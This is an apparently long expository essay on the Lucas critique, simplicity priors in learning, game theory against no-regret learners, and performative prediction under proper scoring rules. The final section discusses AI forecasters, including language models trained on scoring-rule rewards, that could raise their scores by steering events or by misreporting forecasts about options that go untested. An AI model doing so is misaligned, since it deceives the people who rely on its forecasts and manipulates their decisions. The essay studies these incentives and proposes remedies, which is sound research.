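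Such errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would increase firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms expected the credit to last. But a temporary credit gives firms an extra reason to buy before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. Switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the usual method implied, though probably somewhat less if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

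### The Phillips curve

The critique's best-known application is to the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s thought a government could choose any point on the curve and stay there. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that permanently higher inflation would not permanently lower unemployment. According to *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), their objection motivated Lucas's critique.

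Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

While people expect 2% inflation, the data also fit

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

The second formula predicts 4% unemployment at 6% inflation. If a government relies on it and raises inflation to 6%, unemployment falls to 4% at first, because people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 6% and inflation stays at 6%. Something similar happened while Lucas was writing. The statistical Phillips curves of the time roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the later shift in the curve.

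Both formulas fit the old data equally well, and the wrong one is shorter. If the reference to expectations takes 10 extra bits, a learner with a simplicity prior starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong formula. As in the bank example, data from the years of 2% expectations cannot change those odds, but a single year with 6% expectations could. If each formula allows for random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, 6% unemployment at 6% inflation is about 3,000 times as likely under the longer formula, and the odds become about 3 to 1 in its favour. The learner's regret is only about 10 bits, but the learner gets this observation only after a government has acted on the wrong formula.

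Even the 0.5 in the correct formula can depend on policy. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price is unexpectedly high, they can't tell whether demand for their product has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have risen, which is not. They attribute a share

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the surprise to their own market, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. If a more erratic policy triples σ², the share falls to one quarter, and unexpected inflation has only half its former effect on output. A learner that has added expectations to its formula may therefore still have the wrong slope for the next policy.

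These problems may not show up beforehand as poor forecasts. Lucas praised the statistical models' short-term forecasts and attributed much of their success to frequent adjustment. Forecasters ignored most data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted an equation's constant term when its recent errors all fell on one side. These practices work well if θ drifts in small random steps. Suppose each quarterly step has a standard deviation of 0.1. A forecaster who keeps up with the drift faces little extra error next quarter, but the accumulated drift has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 quarters and keeps growing. So a model can forecast the next quarter well but be useless for comparing policies meant to last.

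### Describing aims instead

Lucas's remedy is to model people's preferences, their constraints and how they form expectations, then work out their decisions separately for each policy rule. Most work in this tradition assumes rational expectations, a term John Muth introduced in 1961 for beliefs that match the true probabilities, given what people know. A rational expectation is a self-consistent forecast that the public holds, published or not. If a government keeps inflation at 6% and everyone knows this, the only self-consistent expectation is 6%. Unemployment in the example is then 6%, and it would also be 6% if inflation were steady at 10%.

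Whether aims are simpler than behaviour depends on how many policies the data cover. Suppose people's aims and constraints take 100 bits to describe, while their behaviour under any one policy takes 60. With data from one policy, a simplicity prior favours the description of behaviour. With data from two, describing behaviour takes 120 bits, so the prior favours the description of aims. A simplicity prior would therefore lead a learner with varied enough experience to the economists' approach. Economists who insist on that approach after seeing only one policy are drawing on other knowledge of what people want.

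The remedy works only when the public understands the policy. In Lucas's account, if a government improvises without announcing any pattern, people learn its policy slowly and unsystematically. He doubted that any conceivable model could forecast their response. A government that wants to predict its citizens therefore has to tell them its rule. Unlike Holmes, who had to hide his plans from Moriarty, it gains when they anticipate it.

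### Looking for the shift in past data

Economists can test the critique by finding a date when policy changed and checking whether an estimated relation changed with it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, gathered all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered for actual data. They also ran one such test, for what economists call super exogeneity, on UK money demand, and the result also went against the critique.

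The tests may be unreliable. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) applied the super-exogeneity test to data from a model economy in which the critique was quantitatively important, and found that the test could not detect it in small samples.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, measured how often the tests fail. They simulated an economy 20,000 times, with 82 quarters of data before a policy change and 61 after it. The change was like the one in the United States around 1980, when the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation. Although the policy changed in every run, a standard test found a shift in the equations for output and inflation in no more than 10% of them. The test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the change, but the new policy had cut their variance by more than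 half. Allowing for this made detection about five times as likely, though the test still often missed the shift in output. In real American data, the same correction overturned the earlier finding that the equations were stable.

The simulated change was drastic. Under the weak policy, many different expectations about inflation could be self-fulfilling, while under the stronger policy only one could. The correction made less difference when Lubik and Surico simulated a change between two policies that each allowed only one such expectation. Even so, the older failures to find a shift are weak evidence that people did not react.

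### Deep parameters that move

Economists call the numbers that describe preferences and technology "deep" parameters, because they expect them to survive a change of policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, put this to the test with three small models of the American economy. One predicted inflation and output from past values. The other two assumed rational expectations and households and firms that choose what is best for them, and one of these also allowed for shocks that persist from quarter to quarter. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted all three to data from 1966 to September 1979, just before the Federal Reserve changed its methods, and used them to predict each later quarter up to the end of 1997. These are the correlations between the later predictions and what happened, with output measured as its distance from the economy's normal capacity:

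| Model | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Rational expectations | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| Rational expectations, persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Lucas had already granted that models of past behaviour forecast well over short periods, so the correlations don't refute his critique. The stability tests are stronger evidence against the newer models, because those models were meant to be stable. Using known dates of policy changes, Estrella and Fuhrer found clear shifts in the simpler rational-expectations model, mainly in the average levels it implied, and weaker evidence of shifts in the other rational-expectations model. They found none in the model of past behaviour. When they instead searched for the most likely date of a shift, they found one in that model too, though it was less marked. If the tests often miss real shifts, that could explain why the model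 of past behaviour seemed stable, but it would hardly explain the shifts found in the other two models.

A model of aims can misdescribe people's aims, their constraints or how they form expectations. Some parameters that economists treat as deep describe habits that suit a particular policy. The model in Lubik and Surico's simulations, for instance, gives every firm the same fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. A shop that reprices once a year when inflation is 2% is unlikely to wait that long at 50%, so a big enough change of policy would alter the chance of a price change. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* adds that even the relations economists find in single markets depend on the rest of the economy. The distinction between aims and behaviour is therefore one of degree, and a learner can only look for descriptions that have stayed accurate through more changes than others.

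### When past surprises are enough

These failures would matter less if researchers could predict a new policy's effects from past data without a full model of people's aims. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that this is sometimes possible. Their theorem assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change. It also assumes that policy affects the decisions of households and firms only through the path they expect its instrument, such as the central bank's interest rate, to take. They must respond the same way whether that path comes from a rule or from a one-off departure from it.

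The evidence comes from surprises, moments when a central bank departed from its usual rule or announced that it would. Suppose that an oil shock affects the economy for two years, and that economists have estimated these changes in percentage points:

| Event | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the usual rule | +1 | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
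| Surprise rise in year 1 only | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Announcement in year 1 of a rise in year 2 | 0 | +1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the whole effect of the surprise rise and half the effect of the announcement gives what would have happened if the central bank had not reacted. The interest rate would have stayed unchanged in both years, and inflation would have risen by 2.55 points and then by 1.45.

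A rule that depends on inflation takes one more step. Suppose the new rule raises the interest rate by one point for every extra point of inflation. Add a times the surprise rise and b times the announcement, and choose a and b so that the rule holds in both years:

1 + a = 2 − 0.4a − 0.3b

0.5 + b = 1 − 0.2a − 0.5b

The left sides give the change in the interest rate, and the right sides give the change in inflation. The solution is a = 0.66 and b = 0.25, with inflation up by 1.66 points in the first year and 0.75 in the second. Finding it did not require estimating what households want or how firms set prices.

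The method avoids the Lucas critique because both surprises arrive in the first year, so people make that year's decisions expecting the interest rate that the new rule implies for the second. In 1995 Christopher Sims and Tao Zha had proposed repeating a single kind of surprise every period, which makes the rule hold each time but never leads people to expect it to. When McKay and Wolf tried both methods on a simulated economy, only the full set of surprises at the start gave the right paths for output and inflation.

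Past data can therefore show the effects of a new rule if people have already responded to similar expectations that arose for other reasons. The theorem requires a separate kind of surprise for every period in which the new rule matters, and economists have only a few. With two well-known series of American interest-rate surprises, McKay and Wolf could closely approximate several alternative rules, but not a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

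The result doesn't help the government in the Phillips curve example. The method suits changes in how a central bank responds to the economy's ups and downs, but is unlikely to work for a lasting move from 2% to 6% inflation. It can also fail when people try to infer what the central bank knows from its policy, because a new rule changes what they can infer from each interest-rate move.

The missing surprises made little difference in a later study. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that the available evidence mostly concerns short-lived changes in interest rates. They used that evidence where they could and relied on models of households and firms only for longer-lasting changes. They asked whether policy could have made the post-war economy steadier, and how the recession after 2008 would have gone if interest rates could have fallen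 well below zero. The answers hardly changed when they left the models out.

Their third question was what the Federal Reserve could have done about rising inflation after the summer of 2021, and the answer depended heavily on the model. If firms look far ahead when they set prices, a promise of higher interest rates later would have lowered inflation at once, with little or no loss of output in the short run. If firms give little weight to the distant future, the promise would have been ineffective. Including differences between rich and poor households in the models barely changed the results.

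Both accounts of how firms set prices fit the evidence on short-lived rate changes. Describing how heavily firms discount the future takes at least one extra number, so a simplicity prior would favour the account in which firms are far-sighted. As with the Phillips curve, that preference would be based on the length of the description, and the evidence to correct it might come only after a central bank had relied on such a promise.

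## The view that preferring simple theories of others changes how they behave

A threat works only if people believe it, and one that works leaves no trace in the record because nobody has to carry it out. A learner that prefers short explanations may therefore leave the threat out of its theory of the other side. Several game theorists have studied games in which all the players prefer simple theories of one another, and they find that some forms of cooperation disappear, even though everyone would gain from them.

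### Threats that a simpler theory leaves out

Eliaz (2003), in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts*, studied two players who endlessly repeat a game in which each chooses to share or grab. If both share, each earns 3 points, and a lone grabber earns 4. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a lone sharer earns nothing and two grabbers earn 1 each. In the chicken version, a lone sharer earns 1 and two grabbers earn nothing. A player whose opponent is certain to grab therefore does better by grabbing in the prisoner's dilemma but by sharing in chicken.

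Each strategy is a machine with a finite number of states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule gives the next state for each move the other player might make. "Share until the other grabs, then grab forever", known as the grim strategy, needs two states. Eliaz measures complexity by counting the links that lead from one state to a different one and, separately, the states in which the next state depends on the other player's move. One machine is simpler than another if it is lower on one count and no higher on the other. The grim strategy scores 1 on both counts, and "always grab" scores 0 on both.

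Eliaz looks for Nash equilibria in which no simpler theory of the opponent would have led a player to an equally good reply. Players still put payoffs first and use simplicity only to break ties. Eliaz compares the player to a military commander who depends on an intelligence officer. The officer wants the commander to do well but fears that a complicated report will get garbled on its way up the hierarchy.

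Suppose both players in chicken use the grim strategy and are patient:

1. The best reply to the grim strategy is to share in every round.
2. The theory "the opponent always grabs" is simpler, and the best reply to it is also to share in every round.
3. The officer therefore reports that the opponent always grabs, although the opponent has never done so.
4. A commander who believes this has no reason to threaten retaliation, and just shares.
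5. If neither side threatens the other, each would do better by grabbing, so mutual sharing cannot last.

Eliaz proves that in every equilibrium of repeated chicken, exactly one player grabs in each round. The result depends on allowing a theory that contradicts everything the officer has observed. A learner with a simplicity prior would discard that theory after one round.

Mutual sharing survives in the prisoner's dilemma because only a theory that includes a threat can justify sharing. Grabbing is the best reply to anyone whose moves don't depend on one's own. Patient players either both always share or both always grab, while ordinary game theory allows many other patterns, such as taking turns to grab. The threat must also be the simplest that works, which is the grim strategy of grabbing forever once the other player grabs. A partner who copies the other's last move, and so forgives,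 is ruled out because the grim strategy is a simpler theory of that partner and calls for the same reply.

### Theories that must fit the record

Spiegler (2004), in *Simplicity of beliefs and delay tactics in a concession game*, requires each player's theory to fit every move so far and to have as few states as possible. This requirement is closer to a simplicity prior. After any number of rounds of mutual sharing, "the opponent always shares" fits as well as "the opponent shares until I grab", and it needs only one state. A player who believes the simpler theory does best by grabbing. Sharing that depends on a threat that is never carried out therefore fails this test, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

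A simplicity prior leads to the same mistake. If the threat takes 10 extra bits to describe, the odds against it stay at 1,024 to 1 for as long as both players share. The learner would gain 1 point a round by grabbing from now on if the opponent always shares, and lose 2 a round if the threat is real. At those odds it grabs, however patient it is. It then discovers the threat, but too late if the opponent plays the grim strategy. An opponent who copies the learner's last move would let it return to sharing.

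Spiegler applies the test to bargaining. Two players take turns conceding or refusing until they have made two concessions in total. Each prefers any agreement to none, but wants the other to concede. Suppose player 1 concedes in round 5 and player 2 in round 10. Player 1 could defend the concession by claiming that player 2 would never have conceded first. But a theory with only three states, in which player 2 concedes after a run of refusals, also fits the record. On that theory, player 2 would have conceded in round 6 if player 1 had refused once more, so player 1's concession was a mistake. Player 1 can defend it only by delaying it longer than player 2 does, and the same is true of player 2. Spiegler proves that no equilibrium of this kind has each player conceding once.

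In Spiegler's *Equilibrium in Justifiable Strategies* (2002), players have to defend their choices to an audience that saw only the moves. A player must justify a strategy with the most plausible belief that fits what happened, and simplicity is one possible measure of plausibility.

Players can also make threats visible by provoking them. In Spiegler's *Testing threats in repeated games* (2005), a player may give up an immediate gain because of a threat only after testing it. One example uses a version of chicken in which players A and B each earn 4 if both share and nothing if both grab. If only one grabs, the grabber earns 5 and the sharer 1. B grabs in the first round, A retaliates in the second, and B retaliates for that in the third. A does not retaliate again, and both then share forever, each having seen the other's threat carried out. A earns 5 points less, and B 1 point less, than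 if they had shared from the start. Spiegler shows that permanent sharing in chicken requires at least one player to refrain from retaliating at some point.

### Learning to trust with a penalty on complexity

Learners often group similar situations and expect the same behaviour throughout each group. Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* describes players who know only the average behaviour in each group and respond as if it applied to every case. The average mostly reflects the most common situations. Suppose an opponent always shares after the learner shares, but only one time in five after the learner grabs. If the learner has shared in 95 rounds out of 100 and puts all the rounds in one group, it expects the opponent to share 96% of the time whatever it does, so it sees no reason to share.

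Most applications of Jehiel's idea take the groups as given. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, derives them from a penalty on complexity like those in machine learning. In his model, an infinite sequence of players act in turn, and each sees only what the previous player did. A player who cooperates loses θ points, where θ is between 0 and 1, and gives the previous player 1 point. So a player who cooperates is trusting the next player to respond by cooperating.

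Let s₁ be the chance that the next player cooperates after cooperation, and s₀ the chance after a refusal. A player does at least as well by cooperating as by refusing if s₁ − s₀ is at least θ. In an equilibrium with cooperation, the difference must be exactly θ. If it were larger, everyone would cooperate whatever the previous player had done, and the difference would be zero. If it were smaller, nobody would cooperate. Without a penalty on complexity, full cooperation is possible. For example, when θ is 0.5, players can always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate half the time after a refusal.

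In Spiegler's model, beliefs come from sorting situations into categories and predicting the average behaviour in each. The sorting minimises

c × (number of categories) + mean squared prediction error,

where c is the cost of a category. If θ has only one possible value, there are just two situations to sort, cooperation and refusal. Let p be the long-run share of players who cooperate.

1. Two categories cost 2c and leave no prediction error.
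2. One category costs c and leaves an error of p(1 − p)θ², because behaviour in the two situations differs by θ.
3. The situations therefore stay apart only if p(1 − p)θ² ≥ c.
4. If they merge, players believe that the next player's choice does not depend on their own, so they refuse.

When θ is 0.5, the condition becomes p(1 − p) ≥ 4c, which gives these limits:

| Cost of a category, c | Highest cooperation rate | Rate after cooperation | Rate after refusal |
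|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 86% | 36% |
| 0.0625 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Above 0.0625 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As more people cooperate, refusals become rarer, so a separate category for them improves the predictions less. This undermines the belief that keeps people cooperating.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when it requires a smaller sacrifice. The highest c that allows any cooperation is θ²/4, which is 0.0625 when θ is 0.5 but only 0.01 when θ is 0.2. When the sacrifice is small, a small difference in the next player's response is enough to make cooperating worthwhile, but the penalty on complexity erases small differences.

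Cooperation is also harder to sustain when θ can take several values. Suppose chance picks θ at the start from a list of possible values, and everyone sees it. Spiegler proves that, for almost any list, cooperation cannot last at as many as m values if 2cm³ is greater than 1. With c at 0.01, it can last at no more than three, however long the list is. Even if players must believe that others cooperate less when it costs more, cooperation cannot last at every value once the highest cost is close enough to 1.

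Players in the model have unlimited data, so a penalty on complexity has no statistical purpose. Spiegler therefore treats c as a stand-in for the noise in small samples. Suppose players estimate each response from a limited sample, and the variance of each estimate is v divided by how often the situation occurs. Separate categories then predict better only if p(1 − p)θ² is at least v, so v takes the place of c. Spiegler acknowledges that this defence is incomplete. With noisy estimates, players would almost never find the two choices exactly equal in value. They would therefore stop responding to what the previous player did, and cooperation depends on that response.

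The fixed penalty also distinguishes these players from a learner with a simplicity prior, which penalizes a longer theory only once. At 96% cooperation, 4 players in 100 still refuse, so a learner that keeps watching will eventually see that refusals get a different response. Spiegler's limits on trust therefore apply to such a learner only while its data are scarce, although more data won't reveal a threat that nobody ever provokes.

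### Teaching a learner the wrong lesson

A patient opponent can also choose its moves for what the learner will conclude from them. Suppose a shop sets a low or a high price each day. A rival stays out of the market, enters it for the day, or resells the shop's goods. The table gives their daily profits, with the shop's first:

| Shop's price | Rival stays out | Rival enters | Rival resells |
|---|---|---|---|
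| Low | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 2, 0.1 |
| High | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |

On any given day, a high price earns the shop at least as much as a low one. A rival that reasoned from the shop's interests would therefore expect a high price and enter, and each would earn 1. But suppose the rival learns only from past prices, and the shop picks the low price at random slightly more than half the time. Entering then loses money on average, so the rival learns to stay out, and the shop earns nearly 2 a day. The rival earns nothing, even though it forecasts the odds correctly and has almost no regret.

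The shop's 2 points are its Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a move, or to a probability for each move, before the other player replies. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get almost its Stackelberg value against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero.

This gives each player a reason to avoid being the learner. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considers learning rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs and lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game that has one without randomisation. If one player uses such a rule, the other does better on average over all games by teaching than by adopting a rule of the same kind. Exceptions include games in which a single outcome is best for everyone. Schipper cites laboratory experiments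 in which people seem to have taught opponents for their own benefit, and one in which teaching helped the players reach an equilibrium.

Some learners give away even more. A mean-based learner, in the term Deng and colleagues use, rarely picks an option whose total earnings so far are well below another's. Many standard algorithms work this way, including EXP3. In effect, they treat the opponent as someone who draws each move with fixed odds, which is a very simple theory. Over 100 days, the shop can exploit a rival that always picks the option with the best total:

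1. The shop charges the low price for 50 days. Reselling builds up a total of 5, entering falls to −50, and staying out remains at 0. The rival resells, and the shop earns 2 a day.
2. The shop switches to the high price. Reselling now loses 1 a day, so after five days its total is back to 0.
3. The rival stays out for the last 45 days, because the total for entering needs until day 100 to climb back to 0. The shop earns 3 a day.

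The shop earns 245 points, compared with the 200 it would earn from its best fixed odds. The rival ends with nothing, but no single option would have earned it more over the 100 days, so its regret is zero.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, detects the mistake. It measures how much a learner would have gained by switching to a particular other option every time it chose a given one. The rival would have earned 45 points by entering on the 45 days when it stayed out. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, an opponent can get no more than the Stackelberg value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved that learners need low swap regret to guarantee this limit. If a learning rule can have a swap regret of R, there is a game in which an opponent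 earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the whole run.

A simplicity prior over a wider class of theories would make the shop's second plan much less profitable. After 50 low prices and three high ones, the evidence favors the theory "low through day 50 and high afterwards" over the theory of fixed but unknown odds by about 20 bits. Even if the first theory takes 20 more bits to state, the two now have about equal weight, and the learner enters on day 54. The same prior does not protect against the shop's first plan, which works because the learner forecasts the odds correctly.

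To teach well, an opponent has to know how the learner learns, and even then the best plan may be too hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) considered an opponent who knows a mean-based learner's exact rule and both sides' payoffs. They proved that no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence of moves, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). The proof concerns the hardest cases, in games with many options. It doesn't rule out simple plans like the shop's, or searching for weaknesses by trial and error, as researchers have done to beat Go-playing AI systems. They also show that planning ahead gains little in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an opponent who makes the best reply to the learner's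 current odds each round falls short of the best possible total by no more than the limit on the learner's regret.

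## The view that a forecast should be judged as an action

The shop in the pricing example chose its prices for their effect on a rival that learned from them. A forecaster whose readers react is in a similar position, because each forecast it might publish leads to a different outcome. Some researchers therefore judge a forecast like any other action, by its effects as well as its accuracy. The word "performative" comes from this idea. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that philosophers of language use it for sentences such as "I apologize", which a speaker uses to do something instead of describing it. Perdomo points out that people predict disease and poverty in order to reduce them, and according to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), warnings of future risks ought to be self-defeating.

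### How a reward for accuracy becomes a reward for certainty

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward or penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q expects to do at least as well by reporting q as by reporting any other number, and strictly proper if the forecaster expects every other report to do worse. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9.

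The expected Brier penalty has two parts:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecast's expected loss comes partly from the forecaster's error and partly from the unpredictability of the event itself. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the forecaster can change only its own error. If people react, it can also reduce the unpredictability by making the event more certain.

In the election where some voters like to back winners, with an actual chance of q = 0.2 + 0.6p, the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 had the highest expected squared error. The two parts, which add up to 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², show why:

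| Forecast p | Actual chance q | Error | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Compared with 0.5, a forecast of 0 or 1 adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.09 of unpredictability. A newspaper that wants a good Brier score would therefore do best to forecast a certain winner, because voters' response makes the race less close. Log loss also favors forecasts away from 0.5, but not 0 or 1, because a wrong forecast of 0 or 1 gives an infinite loss. The best forecasts under log loss are about 0.16 and 0.84, which make the actual chance about 0.30 and 0.70 respectively.

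Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied a general version of this reaction, in which the actual chance moves towards the forecast. Suppose a candidate would have a 70% chance if nobody published a forecast, and the actual chance moves 30% of the way towards the forecast. The best forecast under the Brier score is 85%, which raises the chance to 74.5%. Chan also considered the opposite reaction, in which a confident forecast makes the race closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home. The forecaster then scores better by understating the favourite's chances.

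### How general the problem is

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that, under mild conditions and for a randomly chosen smooth reaction function, the probability is zero that a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best expected score. This holds for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule.

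Under the Brier score, the error at a self-consistent forecast is zero, and a tiny change in the forecast leaves it almost at zero because the error is squared. But the same change alters the event's unpredictability in proportion to the slope of the reaction function. The forecaster can therefore improve the score by changing the forecast, unless the reaction function is flat at that point or the event's chance is exactly one half. The election is one of these exceptions, and its self-consistent forecast is the worst one.

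The damage is limited if people react weakly. When the best forecast under the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, it differs from the actual chance by the slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from one half. A slope of 0.1 can cause an error of at most 5 percentage points. Under log loss, the limit is less than half as large. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated about 950 random reactions with five possible outcomes. On average, the straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best-scoring forecast and the five actual probabilities was 0.10.

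For events with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes must differ enormously between forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents for those near 1/2, and they prove that any rule with this guarantee has such unequal stakes. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

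Chan proposes giving the forecaster a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy, and penalising it if an audit finds that it misreported. Adding audits to a proper scoring rule only reduces the distortion, because the reward for manipulation remains. The fixed salary removes that reward, but the scheme needs an auditor who can recognise a false report, and Chan doesn't know how anyone would impose such a penalty on an AI system.

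The question matters for AI because researchers now train language models to forecast with strictly proper scoring rules as the reward, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). Training on events that the forecasts cannot influence gives a model no direct reward for steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, and competition might favour models that raise their scores by influencing events. A model trained on history might also keep pursuing a high score after users deploy it where its forecasts influence events.

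A forecaster that adjusts its forecast to match outcomes, while treating those outcomes as given, has no incentive to steer them. If it settles on a forecast, that forecast is self-consistent, as with the newspaper that kept refitting. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also comes close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader is too small to influence the price much.

### Forecasts for each possible response

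A forecaster can also avoid predicting the response. A conditional forecast states what will happen under each response people might make, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures for several levels of emissions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) applies this to an epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Any unconditional forecast is then wrong, as in the example of the health office that vaccinated. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is still correct after policymakers read it, impose distancing, and few cases follow.

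Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the response separates the forecast from the outcome. The argument has two halves:

1. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response, then the chance of each outcome under a given response is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. Those chances are the correct forecast.
2. If the forecast has another route to the outcome, people may react along that route in a way that contradicts every forecast. For example, citizens who read that cases will soar without distancing may stay at home even if the government does nothing.

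A hidden common cause can also break the separation. Suppose officials have private signs of how severe a wave will be. They impose distancing in every wave after an alarming forecast, but only in severe waves after a reassuring one. Average cases under distancing are then higher after the reassuring forecast, so even a forecast conditional on distancing changes what it predicts.

The list of responses must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant but not of each dish. The forecaster can still influence which dish the professor orders, perhaps by predicting a poor meal so that the professor chooses something cheap. Longer lists need not add much work, because Hudson proves that a user can find the best action by repeatedly halving the list, which would take about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

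### The forecast that nobody tests

A proper scoring rule may reward a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which a city adopts whichever of two policies an expert forecasts is more likely to succeed. Policy A would succeed with probability 0.5 and policy B with probability 0.25. An honest expert leads the city to adopt A and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the expert instead forecasts 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the city adopts B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and the false forecast for A is never tested because the city doesn't adopt A. The simulators in a malign prior would likewise exploit the fact that forecasts about rejected options go untested.

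Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the user always takes the action with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result, which also covers users who choose every action with some probability. If nothing is known about how the forecast affects the choice, no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct forecasts, because the user might pick the less predictable action precisely when the forecast is correct.

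One remedy is for the city to choose partly at random and divide the expert's penalty by the probability of choosing the policy it adopted. That probability then cancels out of the expected penalty, which becomes the sum of the penalties for both policies. The honest expert expects a penalty of 0.44 and the dishonest one 0.53. But the city must sometimes adopt the policy that looks worse, which is unacceptable if that policy could be catastrophic.

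The city could instead reward the expert for the policy's success, judging the forecast entirely as an action. If a success earns 1 point, the honest expert expects 0.5 and the dishonest one 0.25. However, an expert who reports 0.9 for A also expects 0.5, so the city learns which policy is better but not how good it is. Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding an accuracy bonus that is always smaller than the gap in value between the policies, here 0.25. The bonus makes 0.5 the best report for A without making it worthwhile to steer the city towards B. To use this method, the city has to put a number on everything it cares about and know the minimum size of the gap.

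A third method removes the event's unpredictability from the penalty and leaves only the forecaster's error. Nobody can observe that error directly, but the user can estimate it from several similar cases with the same forecast. If the event happens in a share r of n cases, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

With 6 events in 10 cases and a forecast of 0.5, this gives 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average. Under this rule, the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 in the election has an expected penalty of zero, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The expert advising the city now neither gains nor loses by lying about policy A.

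### Forecasters who compete

Hudson makes forecasters compete by giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. They all forecast the same event, so its unpredictability cancels out. With the Brier score, a forecaster gains only if its squared error is smaller than its rivals' average. It gains nothing by making the event easier to predict, because that helps every forecaster equally.

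Suppose two experts who know the true chances advise the city. For each policy the city believes the more favourable forecast, and it adopts the policy with the highest one. The proof that the city ends up with policy A runs as follows:

1. The two scores add up to zero, and each expert can secure at least zero by copying the other. In equilibrium both therefore expect exactly zero.
2. Suppose one expert puts B at 0.6, and the city adopts B. The other can put B at its true 0.25 without changing the city's choice, and gain 0.35², or about 0.12. This contradicts step 1.
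3. Suppose instead that one expert puts A at 0.2. The other can report the true 0.5, which makes the city adopt A, and gain 0.09. This is another contradiction.
4. Both experts therefore report the truth about A, and neither rates B above it. The city adopts A.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. Incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The experts still have little reason to be exact about B, although each could exploit a large enough error by the other.

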